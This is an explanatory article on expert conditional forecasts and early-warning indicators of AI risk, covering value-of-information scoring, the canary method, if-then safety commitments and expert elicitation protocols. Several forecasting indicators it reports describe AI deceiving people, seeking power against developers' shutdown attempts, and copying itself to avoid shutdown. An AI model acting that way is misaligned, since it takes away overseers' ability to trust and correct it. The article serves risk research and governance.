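# Expert Conditional Forecasts and Early-Warning Indicators of Advanced AI Capabilities

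## What is a conditional forecast tied to an early-warning indicator?

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% when the experts supposed that AI had matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

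The 1.5% is a conditional forecast, which is the probability of a later event assuming that an earlier, checkable sign has already appeared. Researchers collect such forecasts about advanced AI because the events that worry them most may be decades away or never happen, while the signs can appear within months. A sign that appears early enough also gives governments and AI companies time to act. The AI systems involved are mostly large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

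### Terms and notation

An indicator (I) is an observable, dated event or test result that serves as a signal of a later event, the outcome (O). In the epidemic case, I is an LLM matching the virologists in the first quarter of 2026, and O is the epidemic of 2028. Each needs resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened, and their wording can change the answer. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the epidemic study, asked forecasters in May and June 2026 when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this because the models had already been released.

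P(O) is the probability of the outcome with nothing supposed. P(I) is the probability that the indicator is met, and P(O|I), read "the probability of O given I", is the conditional forecast. A forecaster who holds these three also holds a fourth, P(O|not I), for the world in which the indicator fails to appear. For any one person the four must satisfy an identity:

P(O) = P(O|I) × P(I) + P(O|not I) × (1 − P(I))

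If a person puts the probability of the epidemic at 0.3%, and at 1.5% given the test result, the identity caps their probability for the test result at 0.3/1.5, or 20%, because P(O|not I) cannot be less than zero. Medians from a group need not obey the identity, because a different person may be the median respondent on each question. Still, the 20% cap is consistent with the respondents' views, since most of them did not expect the test result until after 2030.

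People also use the identity to make their own beliefs consistent. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) describes someone who starts with 10% for an outcome, then estimates how likely a related event is and how likely the outcome would be with and without it. Together, these estimates imply 13% for the outcome. Notation varies between authors. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) uses U for the "ultimate question" and C for the "crux" that bears on it, so its P(U|C) is the P(O|I) used here.

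The notation does not imply that the indicator causes the outcome, and McCaslin and colleagues did not restrict their experts to causal links. A storm is more likely when a barometer is falling, but the barometer doesn't cause the storm. A virology score may be related to an epidemic in a similar way. The score itself harms nobody, but a model that achieves it can probably do other things too, so banning the test would not reduce the risk.

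A panel is the group of people whose forecasts a study collects. Many AI panels combine subject experts with superforecasters, generalists who forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. The epidemic study's panel had 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. A company called Good Judgment Inc. awards the label, but researchers apply it a little loosely. Of the eight "superforecasters" who rated questions for McCaslin and colleagues, seven had the official label and one had a comparable record.

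AI indicators usually come from benchmarks or measurements of uplift. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which allows comparison between AI systems and often with people. Uplift is the increase in people's success at a task caused by access to an AI system, so measuring it requires comparing people who have the AI with people who don't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. For example, in a trial that Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, 5.2% of novices with access to LLMs completed the three core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant.

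AI developers use the term capability threshold for a level of AI ability at which they say stronger safeguards become necessary. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, collects the wordings of these thresholds. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Observing this ability directly would require a dangerous experiment, so developers rely on indicators, mostly test scores, to judge whether a model is close to the threshold.

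A trigger specifies in advance what action will follow a given observation, without stating a probability. An example is "If a model reaches this score, we will not release it until these protections are in place."

### Three questions that people confuse

The epidemic study bears on three different questions about AI and disease, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the others.

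Predicting whether and when the indicator will be met means estimating P(I) for each future date, and the respondents did this badly. Most expected LLMs to cross the line after 2030, but when Williams and colleagues checked, LLMs had already crossed it. The 1.5% could still be right. Predicting the speed of AI progress takes different knowledge from predicting what a capable model would mean for biosecurity, so someone can be five years off on the first and still understand the second. But the two estimates are not completely independent. An indicator that is met much earlier than forecast may have been easier to meet than its designers supposed, and a forecaster who suspects this has reason to revise P(O|I) too.

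A conditional forecast, P(O|I), is the probability of an outcome O if an indicator I is met. A conditional risk of 1.5% leaves a 98.5% chance that no such epidemic happens that year, though people often misread the forecast as a prediction of disaster. If a forecaster learns that I has happened and learns nothing else relevant, the old P(O|I) should become the new P(O), and it is a mistake to keep treating the number as hypothetical. A panel that records its conditional forecasts has in effect said in advance how much it should change its mind if the indicator is met.

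Probabilities alone cannot settle what to do about the risk. Going from 0.3% to 1.5% adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year (1.2% of 100,000), and whether that justifies a particular safeguard depends on what the safeguard costs, how well it works and who pays for it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may reach different conclusions because they weigh security against innovation differently. They add that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given course of action would change that chance. Estimating this requires a further conditional forecast, which supposes that the action has been taken. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of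 safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the epidemic study, includes forecasts of this kind. It gives a median risk of 1.25% if AI brought a demanding laboratory task within reach of half of non-experts, and 0.4% if it did so while AI companies had protections against misuse in place and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

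### Why people ask conditionally

An event with a yearly probability of 0.3% happens about once in 330 years, and one with a yearly probability of 1.5% about once in 67. Nobody can tell these rates apart by waiting a few years, and the larger catastrophes have no past frequency to start from. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely it is that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Most of the respondents will not live to see this question resolve. The median expert gave a 2% chance if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

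Forecasts also get worse over longer time horizons. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* makes this point in presenting a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to write clusters of short-range questions whose answers give an early indication of which imagined future is approaching. McCaslin and colleagues give an example from climate policy. Officials cannot wait until 2100 to find out whether more than two billion people will die or lose their homes to climate change by then. The average global temperature in 2040 answers only part of that question, but they will know it sixty years sooner.

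*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes calculating risk directly from an AI model's capabilities as desirable but currently infeasible, because the chain from capability to harm is too complex. Its method fills the gap with expert judgment, as the nuclear power industry does. Experts look at the hardest benchmark task a model can solve, infer what else such a model could probably do, and use that to estimate the quantities in a risk model.

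Conditional questions can also show where forecasters disagree. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of a catastrophe at about 10% and another at about 1.5%. Both might say 20% if a certain indicator were met and 0.5% if it were not, and differ only in that one gives the indicator a 50% chance and the other 5%. (These numbers are invented; the identity above turns them into 10.25% and 1.475%.) In that case, they disagree about something checkable, and the disagreement will end when the indicator resolves. If they instead agree on the indicator's probability but disagree about P(O|I), seeing the indicator met won't settle their disagreement, and they would do better to argue about mechanisms. Surveys that ask only for a date or a total risk cannot distinguish these cases.

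Everything built on this method is limited by the fact that the indicator can be checked soon but its link to the outcome cannot. The virology result showed that the panel had misjudged the date, but not whether 1.5% was a sensible estimate for the epidemic. Asking conditionally makes part of the uncertainty testable and leaves the rest as expert opinion.

### How the idea developed

The use of warning signs for AI predates the panels. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) calls these signs "canaries", after the birds that miners once took underground to detect bad air. Others had already used the term for AI, but Cremer and Whittlestone were the first to set out in detail how to find such signs, by having experts map which advances depend on which. They criticized the surveys of the time because a spread of predicted dates doesn't show why experts disagree or what would change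 their minds. They also thought that some harms from AI might be too great to deal with after the fact, so a society that waited for proof would act too late. They wanted the warnings to start a public debate and attached no probabilities to them.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change such an estimate, and turned the events the interviewees named into 75 questions with resolution criteria. The epidemic study followed in 2025, with test results and laboratory skills as its indicators. The 2026 survey uses whole scenarios of slow or rapid AI progress as its conditions. These cover more ground but are harder to recognize when they occur.

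AI developers began using warning signs for a different purpose, to decide when to take safety measures. On September 19, 2023, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company published a policy committing it to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out what any such policy should contain, including procedures for catching early warning signs of dangerous capabilities. METR, then called ARC Evals, admitted that no one could be sure of building tests that caught real warnings without constant false alarms. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) wanted governments to go further, with policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones",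 and asked companies for "if-then" commitments until regulation was ready. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish safety policies of this general kind. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies, nine of them with capability thresholds.

The best-known account of the approach is *If-then commitments for AI risk reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) by Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to develop it the year before. In its general form, a developer whose model has capability X must have protections Y in place, and delays deployment or further development until it does. The approach appeals partly because people can commit to it without agreeing on when, or whether, the capability will arrive. People who expect the capability soon can expect the protections soon too, while those who think it will never arrive are agreeing to little more than some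 testing.

So an if-then commitment can do without P(I), but it seems to need P(O|I), since the choice of X and the severity of Y both depend on how much danger X is thought to bring. The early policies mostly described that danger in words rather than as a probability. Sarma and colleagues now urge governments to combine the two lines of work by building forecasts around conditional questions and triggers that refer to concrete, observable indicators. Their two examples are AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own and AI that automates more than half of AI research. They think either should make planners revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines.

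## How are indicators found and ranked?

Almost any fact about AI, from a test score to a company's revenue, could serve as an indicator, and nobody can watch them all. Cremer and Whittlestone propose watching for advances that would make many other advances possible. McCaslin and colleagues, at the Forecasting Research Institute, look instead for events that would change forecasters' minds about the outcome.

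### Artificial canaries

The canary method starts with an event that someone already worries about. The main example in Cremer and Whittlestone is high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that performs as well as an average adult on the mental abilities needed for paid work. Experts begin by naming milestones on the way to the event.

Researchers collecting milestones should ask people only about what they know. A machine-learning researcher can describe where current methods fail but has no special insight into what human-level AI will require, and a psychologist can list human abilities that machines lack. Each limitation then becomes a milestone. For example, if experts complain that AI systems cannot keep learning after training, continual learning becomes a milestone. A larger survey can show which milestones most experts accept.

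Next, a varied group of experts draws arrows between the milestones. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B or, in a stricter version, that B cannot happen without A. The experts may draw separate graphs and merge them in discussion, or draw one together and vote where they disagree. Finally, they pick out the canaries, which are milestones that either have many outgoing arrows or are bottlenecks on the only route to something important.

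Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated this with limitations that 25 experts, from computer scientists to neuroscientists, had named in earlier interviews. One of their three candidate canaries is flexible memory, the ability to store, recognize and reuse knowledge. In their graph, it leads to learning from changing data, learning continually and revising old interpretations. Another is the ability to represent the parts of an input separately, which leads to grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory. The third is the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as a person's intentions.

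This was only a demonstration. The method is supposed to rely on a varied group debating the arrows, but the two researchers drew them alone. The ranking is also fragile, because a few overlooked arrows can change whether a milestone counts as a canary. Cremer and Whittlestone would set a low bar for calling something a canary, since missing an important milestone is worse than watching a harmless one. They also admit that a good map of which milestones make others possible could help researchers build the advanced AI it is meant to warn about.

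Two limitations matter more for early warning. The graph has no dates, so it doesn't show whether a canary gives ten years' notice or ten days'. It also depends on abilities arriving in some order, and no milestone would come first if larger models improved at everything together.

### From a worry to a question

Flexible memory is not yet an indicator in the sense used here, because two people could study the same AI system and disagree about whether it has reached that milestone. McCaslin and colleagues put much of their effort into this problem.

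The researchers conducted 24 interviews of about an hour each. The interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a population below 5,000, then suggested events that would raise the estimate a lot. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening. The interviewee picked the best event for an early date, usually 2030, and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. They then repeated this for two later dates, often 2050 and 2070, to produce a series of events that each raised the estimate. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram that branches at each event according to whether it happens, with a revised probability at the end of each branch. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the best questions. Despite the 10% rule, people tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events over duller, more likely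 ones.

Most of these suggestions were too vague to check, so a separate team wrote the resolution criteria. For each suggestion, a writer compared several versions of a question on a fixed list of points, including how much of the original idea each captured, how easily someone could check it and how hard it was for forecasters to understand. The writer also imagined cases in which a version would give a false positive, resolving "yes" although what the expert feared had not happened, or a false negative, resolving "no" although it had.

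One expert imagined a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of an important administrative part of their lives, this does significant harm, and the response is inadequate. The finished question resolves "yes" if any of five things happens by 2030. Two of these are AI systems keeping 1% of a country's population from some of their money for a year, and AI systems stopping 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from voting in a national election. The other three concern travel, internet access, and housing or jobs.

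To help forecasters judge the thresholds, the writers added comparisons, such as the nearly 800,000 accounts that UK banks froze over suspected financial crime in 2019/2020. The UK's population is about 67 million, so the 1% threshold is roughly 670,000 people. If banks handed the same screening to AI and the freezes lasted a year, the question could come close to "yes" even though nothing had happened that the expert would call a warning shot. Yet an AI system that stopped 4% of citizens from voting would not count. The expert's idea also included an inadequate response, but the criteria leave this out, so a country that noticed the problem and fixed it well would still count.

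Joining a question's conditions with "or", as in the lockout question, catches more of the cases that matter but also more that don't. Joining them with "and" has the opposite effect. Another expert worried that a deployed AI system would do something bad or deceptive and that an analysis would show it was no mistake. The written question can resolve "yes" in three ways, one of which requires only that a leading AI company publicly report deceptive behavior by one of its most advanced systems. Neither deployment nor damage is required, so a company's report that a model lied in a laboratory test could satisfy the criteria.

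The writers also adjusted thresholds to keep the answers uncertain, because people learn little from a question whose answer is obvious. One expert had suggested watching for AI that buys more than $1 million of goods or services a year on its own. The finished question sets much higher thresholds, such as AI handling 40% of purchasing at a company with revenue of at least $500 million. Some suggestions never became finished questions, including one about a future in which, among other things, the economy is "getting crazy".

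### How much would an answer teach?

An indicator that would double someone's estimate is worth little if it almost never appears, and so is one that appears often but changes nothing. Value of information (VOI) combines the size of each change in belief with its probability:

VOI = P(I) × KL(P(O|I)‖P(O)) + P(not I) × KL(P(O|not I)‖P(O))

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. It can be understood as the cost of being out of date. Suppose a forecaster earns a log score, the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happens. New information has moved their honest probability from p to q, but they carry on reporting p. If the outcome happens, which has probability q, they score ln(q/p) less than they would have by reporting q. If it doesn't, the difference is ln((1−q)/(1−p)). Their average loss is therefore:

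KL(q‖p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1−q) × ln((1−q)/(1−p))

This is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. The forecaster does not yet know whether the indicator will appear, so VOI averages the two possible cases. VOI is therefore the gain in log score the forecaster expects from finding out.

The most valuable indicator imaginable would reveal the outcome itself. P(O|I) would then be 1 and P(O|not I) would be 0, and the formula for VOI reduces to:

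H(O) = −P(O) × ln P(O) − (1−P(O)) × ln(1−P(O))

This is the entropy of O, a standard measure of uncertainty. Dividing VOI by it gives the percentage of the maximum, which is the share of their uncertainty about O that the forecaster expects the indicator to remove.

Suppose someone puts the outcome at 5%, gives the indicator a 20% chance, and would move to 15% if it appeared. The identity from the previous section fixes the remaining probability: P(O|not I) = (5% − 20% × 15%) / 80% = 2.5%. The calculation then runs as follows:

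- If the indicator appears: KL = 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.05) + 0.85 × ln(0.85/0.95) ≈ 0.070
- If it does not: KL = 0.025 × ln(0.025/0.05) + 0.975 × ln(0.975/0.95) ≈ 0.008
- VOI ≈ 0.2 × 0.070 + 0.8 × 0.008 ≈ 0.020
- H(O) ≈ 0.199, so the indicator resolves about 10% of the uncertainty

So even an indicator that would triple the estimate, and that has a one-in-five chance of appearing, reduces the forecaster's uncertainty by only about 10% on average. If the indicator appears, the estimate rises from 5% to 15%, and the forecaster becomes less sure whether the outcome will happen. The average reduction comes from the four cases in five in which the indicator doesn't appear and the forecaster becomes slightly more confident that the outcome won't happen.

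An alarming event can have no value as an indicator. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, the code behind one of its studies, an imaginary forecaster called Eve gives a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. Her estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is 3% whether or not this happens, so the event's value of information (VOI) is zero.

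Dividing by the entropy puts worried and skeptical forecasters on the same scale. A forecaster who gives a probability of 0.1% is already almost certain, and can learn at most about a sixtieth as much as one who gives 20%. Without the division, every indicator would score close to zero for the skeptic.

### What the forecasters valued

Eight superforecasters first spent about a minute judging each of the 75 questions. McCaslin and colleagues then chose 11 of the questions, plus two popular ones from the forecasting website Metaculus, for a survey that allowed about 20 minutes per question. A later survey added two more interview questions and eight more from Metaculus and a similar site, Manifold Markets. Eleven experts also rated some of the questions, but only four to six answered each one.

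The scores below are average percentages of the maximum. An "aligned" system is roughly one that reliably does what its developers intend. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.

| Indicator and date | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat (2050) | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel, internet access, housing or jobs (2030) | 3.6% | 1.3% |
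| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (2030) | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers try to shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power (2050) | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Specialists judge that extinction-level pathogens will be possible and affordable (2030) | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| AI spending is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention (2070) | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No aligned AGI exists (2070) | 0.4% | 14.7% |
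| AI outscores most of a group of graduate students in a broad exam (2040, from Metaculus) | 0.1% | 4.2% |

Among questions with dates up to 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones (p = .025). The averages were about 1.2% of the maximum for interview questions and 0.1% for popular ones. For later dates the ratio was eleven, but with so few questions the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than any of the ten popular ones.

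The comparison gives the interview questions an advantage. The researchers picked most of the 13 questions because they scored well in the first round, but picked the platform questions for popularity, and people on those platforms were not trying to write indicators of extinction. The experiment suggests that interviews followed by filtering produce better indicators than choosing popular questions does, but it doesn't show that a typical expert suggestion is nine times better. The question about AI purchasing, which the researchers drew at random from the bottom half of the first round, scored only 0.02%.

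Single answers also had a large effect. One superforecaster put extinction at 0.1%, gave the lockout only a 0.5% chance, and said that it would raise the risk to 10%. That answer scored 25% of the maximum, while the other seven answers averaged about 0.5%. In absolute terms, this person expected to learn a tenth as much as the forecaster in the worked example, but dividing by a very small entropy made the percentage large. The top figure in the table, 6.3%, also depends on one strong opinion. McCaslin and colleagues defend using the mean by arguing that one extreme view in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one. Dropping the 25% answer would cut the average for the 2030 interview questions to about 0.8%, still several times the figure for the popular questions. But the order within the table means little, since no difference between two individual questions was statistically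 significant.

The snap judgments are a more serious weakness, because they helped decide which questions were considered further. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between a superforecaster's snap ratings and the same person's considered ratings two months later was 0.03. Every superforecaster who gave the revenue question a snap rating scored it at zero, and it was kept only because colleagues of the researchers, standing in for the experts, had ranked it highly. The superforecasters later placed it second among the 2030 questions. The stand-ins were also unreliable, since their ratings of the 2030 questions were negatively correlated with those of the real experts. The roughly 60 questions that the researchers set aside may well include better indicators than any in the table. Ratings of the later questions were more stable overall, though not for those with low scores.

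Because of how the experts were chosen, the disagreement between the two columns could come from differences in expertise, forecasting skill or how worried people already were about AI. The researchers found their interviewees through their funder and their own contacts, and 13 of the 21 experts put the probability of extinction from AI above 10%. The experts who rated the questions gave an average probability of about 17%, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters.

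With that caution, the pattern is plausible. Superforecasters rated visible harm highly, and experts gave higher ratings to whether anyone had solved alignment. The two groups can also interpret the same event differently. If no aligned AGI exists by 2070, the experts would become more worried, while the superforecasters would on average become slightly less worried, perhaps because they would conclude that no AGI of any kind existed.

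Some of the highest-scoring indicators would make poor warnings because VOI does not account for lead time, the time between a sign and the moment when a response must be ready. One such indicator, AI having killed a million people, would come very late. Experts found the questions for 2040 to 2070 far more informative than those for 2030, at 5.9% of the maximum against 0.6%, but an indicator that resolves in 2070 may leave little lead time. Anyone choosing indicators to act on would have to weigh how informative each one is against how early it resolves.

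Indicators also overlap, so their values cannot simply be added up. McCaslin and colleagues therefore asked the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of four highly rated events: the lockout, the pathogen judgment, the mass deaths and the power-seeking AI. Seven replied. On average, their estimated probability of extinction would be 10.7 times as high if all four events happened and 0.3 times as high if none did. Between July 2023 and this survey in early 2024, two of the seven had roughly quadrupled their unconditional estimates, a larger change than most single indicators were expected to cause. The researchers could not tell whether news or the exercise itself had caused the increase.

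### Value of discrimination

An indicator can matter to two people without bringing them any closer together. Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much of the disagreement between two forecasters an indicator is likely to remove. Call their disagreement D. It combines what each would gain, in log score, by adopting the other's probability if the other were right. Then:

VOD = D now − [P(I) × D if I appears + P(not I) × D if it does not]

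The two forecasters may also disagree about P(I), so McCaslin and colleagues use the geometric mean of their odds. If one says 50% (odds of 1 to 1) and the other 10% (1 to 9), the result is odds of 1 to 3, or 25%. VOD can be expressed as a percentage of the current disagreement. For the invented pair in the previous section, who differed only about how likely the indicator was, this would be 100%, because they would agree completely once they knew the answer. A negative VOD means the pair should expect their disagreement to grow.

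If two people agree on how likely an indicator is, checking it will not, on average, narrow the gap between their forecasts. Suppose a worried forecaster is at 20% and a skeptic at 1%, and both give the indicator a 25% chance of appearing. If it appeared, the worried forecaster would move to 32% and the skeptic to 2.5%. If it didn't, they would move to 16% and 0.5%. The gap of 19 points would become 29.5 or 15.5 points, and the probability-weighted average of those is still 19. Measured with KL divergence, the expected disagreement would be at least as large as before.

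The Forecasting Research Institute went looking for near-term indicators that would narrow a gap of this kind in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. They read background material, argued online and in video calls, and searched for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, that would change their estimates of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. (A journal version followed, Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).)

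Hardly anyone changed their estimate much. The worried group's median went from 25% to 20% and the skeptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. One of the best near-term questions they found would close only about 5% of the gap when it resolved, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair. The Forecasting Research Institute doubts that misunderstanding explains the continued disagreement, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

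Most of the disagreement lay beyond 2030. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% among the worried and 90% among the skeptics. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave similar probabilities, 40% and 30%, to at least one very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or a major fall in population, over the next thousand years. Test results from the 2020s can do little to settle this kind of disagreement.

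One of the strongest indicators was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would take a real demonstration seriously, and the worried group would be somewhat reassured by several more years of progress without one. Many commonly debated subjects, such as AI's near-term economic effects, were weak indicators. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. That may be sensible for an individual, but it makes a poor warning sign because the peers would need other evidence to go on.

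Wording could even determine whether an event raised or lowered concern. In this study, the worried group said they would become less worried after a series of escalating incidents in which AI killed many people or did great damage, mostly because they expected society to respond. In the conditional trees study, experts with similar views, some of them the same people, said the lockout would nearly double their estimate. Replying to a reader who found that result odd, the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that a lockout might provoke less of a response or be harder to recover from, and warned that so few answers could be misleading. VOI treats a rise and a fall in risk alike, so anyone who wants to act on an indicator also needs to know whether it would raise or lower the risk estimate.

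The two studies are not independent, since all eight superforecasters in the conditional trees study had also spent those weeks debating the worried group. They had thought about the subject far more than most forecasters and had heard many of the experts' reasons for worry. McCaslin and colleagues want larger groups to rate the questions, and in August 2024 they posted four of the indicators on Metaculus, each paired with the question about extinction. They also suggest testing the VOI scores by surveying the original participants again as the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether people change their minds as much as they said they would. This would not show whether those changes are justified, and the Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far a group that forecasts 2030 well should be trusted about 2100.

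## How are conditional probabilities elicited from experts?

The scores that rank indicators are calculated from probabilities that people state, but knowing a subject well doesn't make someone good at stating probabilities. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three things: knowing a field, being able to apply that knowledge to a new situation, and being able to express it as a number with the right amount of doubt. A virologist who estimates what would follow if AI matched her at troubleshooting needs all three, but her training was mainly in virology.

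An elicitation protocol is a fixed procedure for asking people for probabilities and combining their answers. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, call a protocol structured if it uses several experts, avoids free-for-all discussion and asks only questions whose answers someone could in principle check. ISPOR's *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols for Healthcare Decision Making* describes five such protocols. AI researchers have used at least two of them, Delphi and IDEA.

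### Delphi

A member of a Delphi panel answers a questionnaire alone and explains her answers. In the next round she reads what the others wrote, without their names, and may change her own answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful member to sway the group. The written explanations also reveal disagreements that come only from different readings of a definition.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, once assuming business as usual by governments and companies and once assuming that they took pragmatic safety measures. Under business as usual, the experts' mean probability that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years was 21.5%.

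Saeri and colleagues count either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as a catastrophe. They acknowledge that these outcomes may not be equally bad and that experts may have pictured different ones. More rounds help experts interpret the definition in the same way, but it would still group unlike outcomes together.

### IDEA

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each participant researches the questions and answers them privately. The group then sees everyone's answers, debates the evidence and clears up ambiguous wording. Each participant then gives a second private answer. The participants don't have to agree, because an analyst combines the final answers mathematically.

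Participants answer each question in four parts: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the extremes. Starting with the extremes makes people consider how they might be wrong before they settle on a number. Hemming and colleagues cite research in which this format reduced overconfidence.

Researchers also tested the whole IDEA protocol on questions whose answers would soon be known. Seventy-six people with varying expertise, in eight randomly formed groups, estimated 14 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish and the number of days with water above 28°C. The groups' pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and the discussion round improved both. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that IDEA has also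 helped groups predict which scientific findings would replicate, and *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites early studies in which it did well against prediction markets. Some of this evidence comes from people who helped develop the protocol. A larger worry is that nobody has measurements of epidemics caused with the help of AI, whereas reef scientists have years of data to start from.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses IDEA to estimate how AI changes the risk of cyberattacks. The experts practice estimating probabilities, and superforecasters question their reasons during the discussion. One risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. To test the expert review of the baseline estimates, which describe the risk without AI, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, as well as the arguments supporting those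 three. He objected to all three.

### Cooke's method

IDEA usually weights all participants' estimates equally. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to people who do well on test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know.

For each quantity, an expert states three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four ranges, and over many test questions the truth should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call those expected shares p and the shares actually observed s. With N test questions, the expert's calibration score is:

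C = probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × KL(s‖p)

KL is the same measure of difference used for value of information. C is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance alone. The expert's weight is C multiplied by a score for how narrow their stated ranges are, or zero if C is below a cut-off.

Suppose there are 20 test questions. For one expert, the true values fall into the four ranges 1, 9, 9 and 1 times, as expected, so C = 1. For another, they fall into each range 5 times, so half of them lie outside the expert's 90% intervals. KL(s‖p) is then about 0.51, 2N × KL is about 20.4, and C is about 0.0001. The second expert therefore has almost no influence on the result, regardless of reputation.

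Hemming and colleagues cite a review of 73 studies, which found that weighting experts by performance can improve group estimates. But according to Hanea and colleagues, nobody has compared Cooke's method with IDEA and its main rivals in an experiment large enough to show which is best.

The method is also hard to apply to advanced AI, because the test questions need to require the same skill as the real ones. Analysts don't have a set of twenty past cases in which AI reached a given level of capability and researchers then counted epidemics. They could test people on recent benchmark results instead, but those questions would reward skill at predicting AI progress rather than judging its consequences.

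### Paired questions on forecasting platforms

On a platform such as Metaculus, a conditional question appears as two questions: how likely is the outcome if the indicator is met, and how likely is it if the indicator is not met? When the indicator resolves, the platform cancels the question whose condition turned out false and keeps the other open. Unlike members of a one-off panel, participants can usually revise their forecasts as news arrives.

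The evidence for this way of working comes mostly from geopolitics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that most superforecasters earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Later research found that they stayed accurate for several years. But their questions resolved fairly soon, whereas the "if yes" half of a conditional pair may never resolve. Someone who gives the indicator a 5% chance thinks there is a 95% chance that the platform will cancel that half, so they have little reason to spend much time researching it.

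### What to put after the "if"

A condition based on a single indicator, such as one test score, is easy to recognize but gives panelists little to reason from. A whole scenario gives them more, but they may focus on different parts of it. Researchers can also let the experts choose the conditions. In *Causal Approach to Determining the Environmental Risks of Seabed Mining*, researchers interviewed experts about what affects what, merged their answers into one causal map, and then added conditional probabilities to it.

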